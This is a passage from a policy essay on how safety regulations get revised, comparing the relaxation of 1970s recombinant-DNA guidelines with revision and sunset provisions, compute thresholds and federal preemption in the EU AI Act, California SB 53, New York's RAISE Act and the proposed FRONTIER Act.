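The Cruise case also shows how a trial can fail. The state accused the company of leaving out the dragging when it first described the crash, and Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. A trial is useful only if regulators can check what the company tells them. Trials are also a poor way to learn about accidents too severe to allow even once.

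### How scientists relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone the kinds of experiment that worried them most. The following February about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous.

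The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned others to one of four levels of laboratory, from P1, which was little more than an ordinary bench, to P4, which had airlocks and sealed cabinets. Many experiments also required bacteria that researchers had weakened so they could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

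Some people thought this was too lenient. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of residents studied it, then allowed it with extra conditions. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become the source of an epidemic. NIH scientists led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin then tested the danger directly. In a maximum-containment (P4) laboratory, they put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily, into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice almost never became infected. The NIH relaxed its guidelines for recombinant DNA research in January 1979 and again in 1980, and by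 the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from them.

The rules stayed open to revision partly because they were conditions attached to research grants, which the NIH's director could change after public notice, without a vote in Congress. A standing committee met several times a year to consider changes. The guidelines also allowed much of the research to continue, so scientists kept learning about the bacteria. They could test the main fear on mice in a sealed room without risking an epidemic. The people the rules burdened also knew how to produce evidence against them.

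That last advantage is also a reason for suspicion. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists' wish to avoid outside control, and later commercial pressure, drove the relaxation more than the evidence did. She notes that the Falmouth discussions focused more on epidemics than on the risk to laboratory workers. Genentech and other companies were already competing to make insulin and other drugs in bacteria. These interests probably did make the NIH move faster. But nearly fifty years of routine use suggest that the relaxation was right, whatever the motives.

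The rules stayed open to revision partly because there was no disaster, either before they were written or after. Since no disaster had prompted them, relaxing them did not mean dishonouring victims or rejecting an inquiry's findings. Scientists had proposed them for fear of what might happen, and could say without much embarrassment that the fear had been exaggerated. The lack of a later disaster also kept Congress from acting. A single death that newspapers could connect with the research would probably have revived the bills of 1977. A death had a similar effect in gene therapy. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a 1999 trial, which led to the suspension of trials at the university running it and to tighter federal oversight. The field took more than a decade to recover.

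The clean record was weak evidence, however. Suppose laboratories had worked for 1,500 laboratory-years by 1979 without a serious infection. By a standard rule of thumb, that would rule out only rates above about one in 500 laboratory-years, with 95 per cent confidence. Nobody would accept such a high risk of an epidemic. The mouse experiments and the knowledge of how the bacteria behave were much better reasons to relax the rules, though the lack of an accident made doing so politically easy. We can learn little from Asilomar about whether officials could have relaxed the same rules after a real outbreak.

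### Revision provisions in AI law

By December 2026 the European Union and several American states had passed laws on the most capable AI models, but Congress had not. The main federal proposal on transparency and testing is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which was introduced and sent to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The table covers the European act as adopted in 2024, New York's RAISE Act in its final form, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

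| Law or bill | Computing threshold | Who can change the threshold | Scheduled review | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Lists of high-risk and banned uses yearly; whole act by August 2029, then every four years | None |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | State legislature | Yearly advice from the Department of Technology on the definitions | None |
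| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | State legislature | Yearly report by a new state office | None |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Department, upwards only | Rules for companies' safety plans yearly; thresholds every two years | None, but emergency orders lapse |

None of these laws has an expiry date, so their supporters never have to argue for renewing them. The European act comes closest to planned adaptation, because the Commission must look for new evidence and can act on some of it. It can add uses to the high-risk list, but can remove one only if the overall level of protection doesn't fall, and legislators fixed the basic definitions. California's department can only advise the legislature, which is free to ignore its first report, due by 1 January 2027. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that SB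 53's stricter duties apply only to covered companies that earn more than $500 million a year. That threshold is also written into the statute.

New York revised the bill its legislature passed in June 2025, and the final version will take effect in January 2027. The first version tied incidents to very large harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. The final one adopts California's definition of a reportable incident, as Sidhu and colleagues describe, but gives companies 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. A new office in New York's financial regulator can write rules to carry out the law.

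The most carefully designed sunset is in the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers. If the commerce secretary believed a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, the secretary could restrict it for up to 45 days while the company asked for a hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new written finding based on the facts at that time. Each order would have to state what would end it. By contrast, the Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on its orders. The FRONTIER Act would also forbid officials to restrict a model on these grounds in any other way, which would rule out improvised controls like those of June.

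Even here, if an order stopped all use of a model, there would be little evidence after 90 days of whether the danger was real. The bill allows the secretary to avoid this by restricting only some uses and letting the company run tests.

The largest companies would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation", a government-licensed private inspector with access to unredacted records at any time. This would be a big improvement on the outside investigators' six-day visit to OpenAI, but each company would choose and pay its own inspector, whereas an airline doesn't choose or pay the people who investigate its crashes. The sponsors seem to have seen the problem, since government auditors would report every year on whether the inspectors were still independent of the industry.

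### How a fixed threshold goes stale

These laws use computing power to pick out the most capable models because it is easy to measure. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model just at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations today could have equally capable successors well below it within two years:

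| Years from now | Operations needed for the same performance | Cost, if it starts at $100 million and hardware prices stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $100 million |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | $12.5 million |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |

The estimate is uncertain. If the cost halves every 14 months, at the slow end of the estimated range, it would be about $30 million after two years, and if it halves every 5 months, it would be under $4 million. Either way, a company could train an equally capable model without being covered.

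California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that months later the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind R1, one of the best systems of its day. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and salaries, but a law that counted only the training run would have left them out too, and so would not have covered the model.

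A fixed threshold also comes to cover too many models. Leading developers have been increasing the computing power used to train their largest models several-fold each year, so a threshold that once applied only to the most advanced models soon applies to models far behind them. Regulators then spend time on companies that the law was not meant to reach. Raising the threshold fixes this but makes the first problem worse.

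The FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise the threshold, even though they would have to set it at the level that best separates dangerous models from safe ones, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The bill's spending thresholds have the same weakness. A company would have to spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earn more than $50 million, before it had to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor, so an efficient newcomer with a dangerous model might face only the basic duties to publish a report and disclose incidents.

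However, if a regulator redefines "frontier model" or "incident" every year, nobody can compare this year's figures with last year's. Sidhu and colleagues raise this problem for systems that classify incidents by the technology involved. The regulator could reduce it by publishing figures under both the old and new definitions for a while.

### One federal rule or several state rules

The FRONTIER Act would bar new state requirements for disclosure, audits and incident reports, so governments would also try fewer rules at once. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the bar covers existing laws, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. A single federal regime would replace these three. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and set conditions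 for the AI systems they buy.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft, published in June, would have set aside state laws for only three years. States could then have regulated again, drawing on three years of federal experience. The July bill has no such limit. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan has not yet published the text of her November proposal to keep stricter state laws. Ted Lieu, who is writing a bill on testing and disclosure, also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

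How much evidence would be lost is debatable. New York copied California's definition of an incident, so the two state laws aren't independent experiments. Companies also offer the same models in every state, and a company facing two deadlines will probably just meet the earlier one. If a catastrophe never happens, no one will be able to say which state's rules prevented it. Comparing states can still show which forms of reporting produce useful information and which mostly produce paperwork. New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline would make a good comparison, because faster reports are likely to contain more mistakes.

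The bill's sponsors want one standard because they say a patchwork of state rules would be a burden, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. It would be if the rules conflict. Winter and Bullock would let Congress override state laws, but only on matters where it has already decided on a federal rule. They criticise a 2025 proposal, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1, because it would have suspended almost all state AI laws for ten years and offered nothing in their place. The FRONTIER Act does offer a replacement.

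### Preparing to regulate, or passing an imperfect law now

Winter and Bullock use the term "radical optionality" for a strategy of avoiding restrictive rules in the short term while governments build up their ability to regulate well later. They want governments to require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, improve security at AI companies and hire more experts. The strategy is radical because of the spending they would accept. The stakes could be as high as those of the Industrial Revolution, so they would fund a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, as long as it did little harm to innovation.

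Gailmard and colleagues point to two difficulties in regulating technology. Governments have often predicted it poorly. Congress, for example, passed a law on home audio recording in 1992 that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Rules are also hard to change once a government has committed to them, which is the lock-in argument of Arthur and Pierson. Expertise takes years to build, so a government that waits for clear danger before hiring anyone may regulate in a hurry and badly. The United States still has much of that expertise to build. Gailmard and colleagues note that its AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic alone.

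The main objection is that the option to revise rules is worth nothing if nobody uses it. The transportation safety board had expert staff, good information and a clear recommendation on train controls, yet Congress took almost forty years to act. As a partial answer, Winter and Bullock suggest writing rules in advance that take effect only if a stated condition occurs, such as a model passing a certain test of dangerous ability. That would remove the need for a new vote in a crisis, but someone would still have to choose the right condition, and companies would have a reason to argue about whether a model had met it.

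A second approach is to pass a decent law when one is available. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025) made this case for the original RAISE Act, which required companies spending at least $100 million on training to publish a safety plan and take "appropriate" precautions against "unreasonable" risks of disaster. Critics called these words vague and doubted that the state could enforce them. Salib replied that these objections apply to almost any law, and that rejecting this one would more likely lead to a worse law or none than to a better one. He expected no federal law on AI safety soon, and a year and a half later there still isn't one.

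Salib also defended the law's vague wording. Nobody yet knows the best precautions, and what counts as "appropriate" can change with the evidence while the text stays the same. A law like this might therefore adapt better than one with detailed technical requirements. But companies may not learn what the law requires until a court decides.

The main objection to acting now is that an imperfect law may never be improved. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a threshold that is outdated in two years could remain in force for twenty. This objection is strongest against bans and fixed numbers, and weaker against a duty to publish a plan, which a company can update every year.

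Both camps support publication and reporting duties and would let states act while Congress does not, but they disagree over whether to add a general duty of care now. Bullock (2026) also recognises the objection, from people who distrust regulators, that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them.

When officials can easily revise a rule, companies can more easily get them to weaken it, which is another weakness of both strategies. Companies follow every revision because their profits depend on the result, while most voters take an interest only after a disaster. In New York, after the industry lobbied against the RAISE Act, the governor negotiated changes that dropped the general duty of care and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

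Changes of government can also reopen safety rules. The Biden administration proposed that developers report safety tests to the Commerce Department, which would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Winter and Bullock report that the companies did not object to the basic idea, but the proposal was still dropped after President Trump revoked the order it was based on. In November 2025 the EPA asked a court to strike down the stricter limit on fine particles that it had adopted the year before.

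The recombinant-DNA case shows that a weaker rule isn't always worse. The test is whether new evidence or pressure caused the change, and outsiders can judge that only if officials publish their reasons. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to publish a decision on its thresholds, and the basis for it, every two years. But officials could only raise the thresholds, so companies could use each review to ask for an exemption, while someone with evidence that a smaller model was dangerous would have to persuade Congress.
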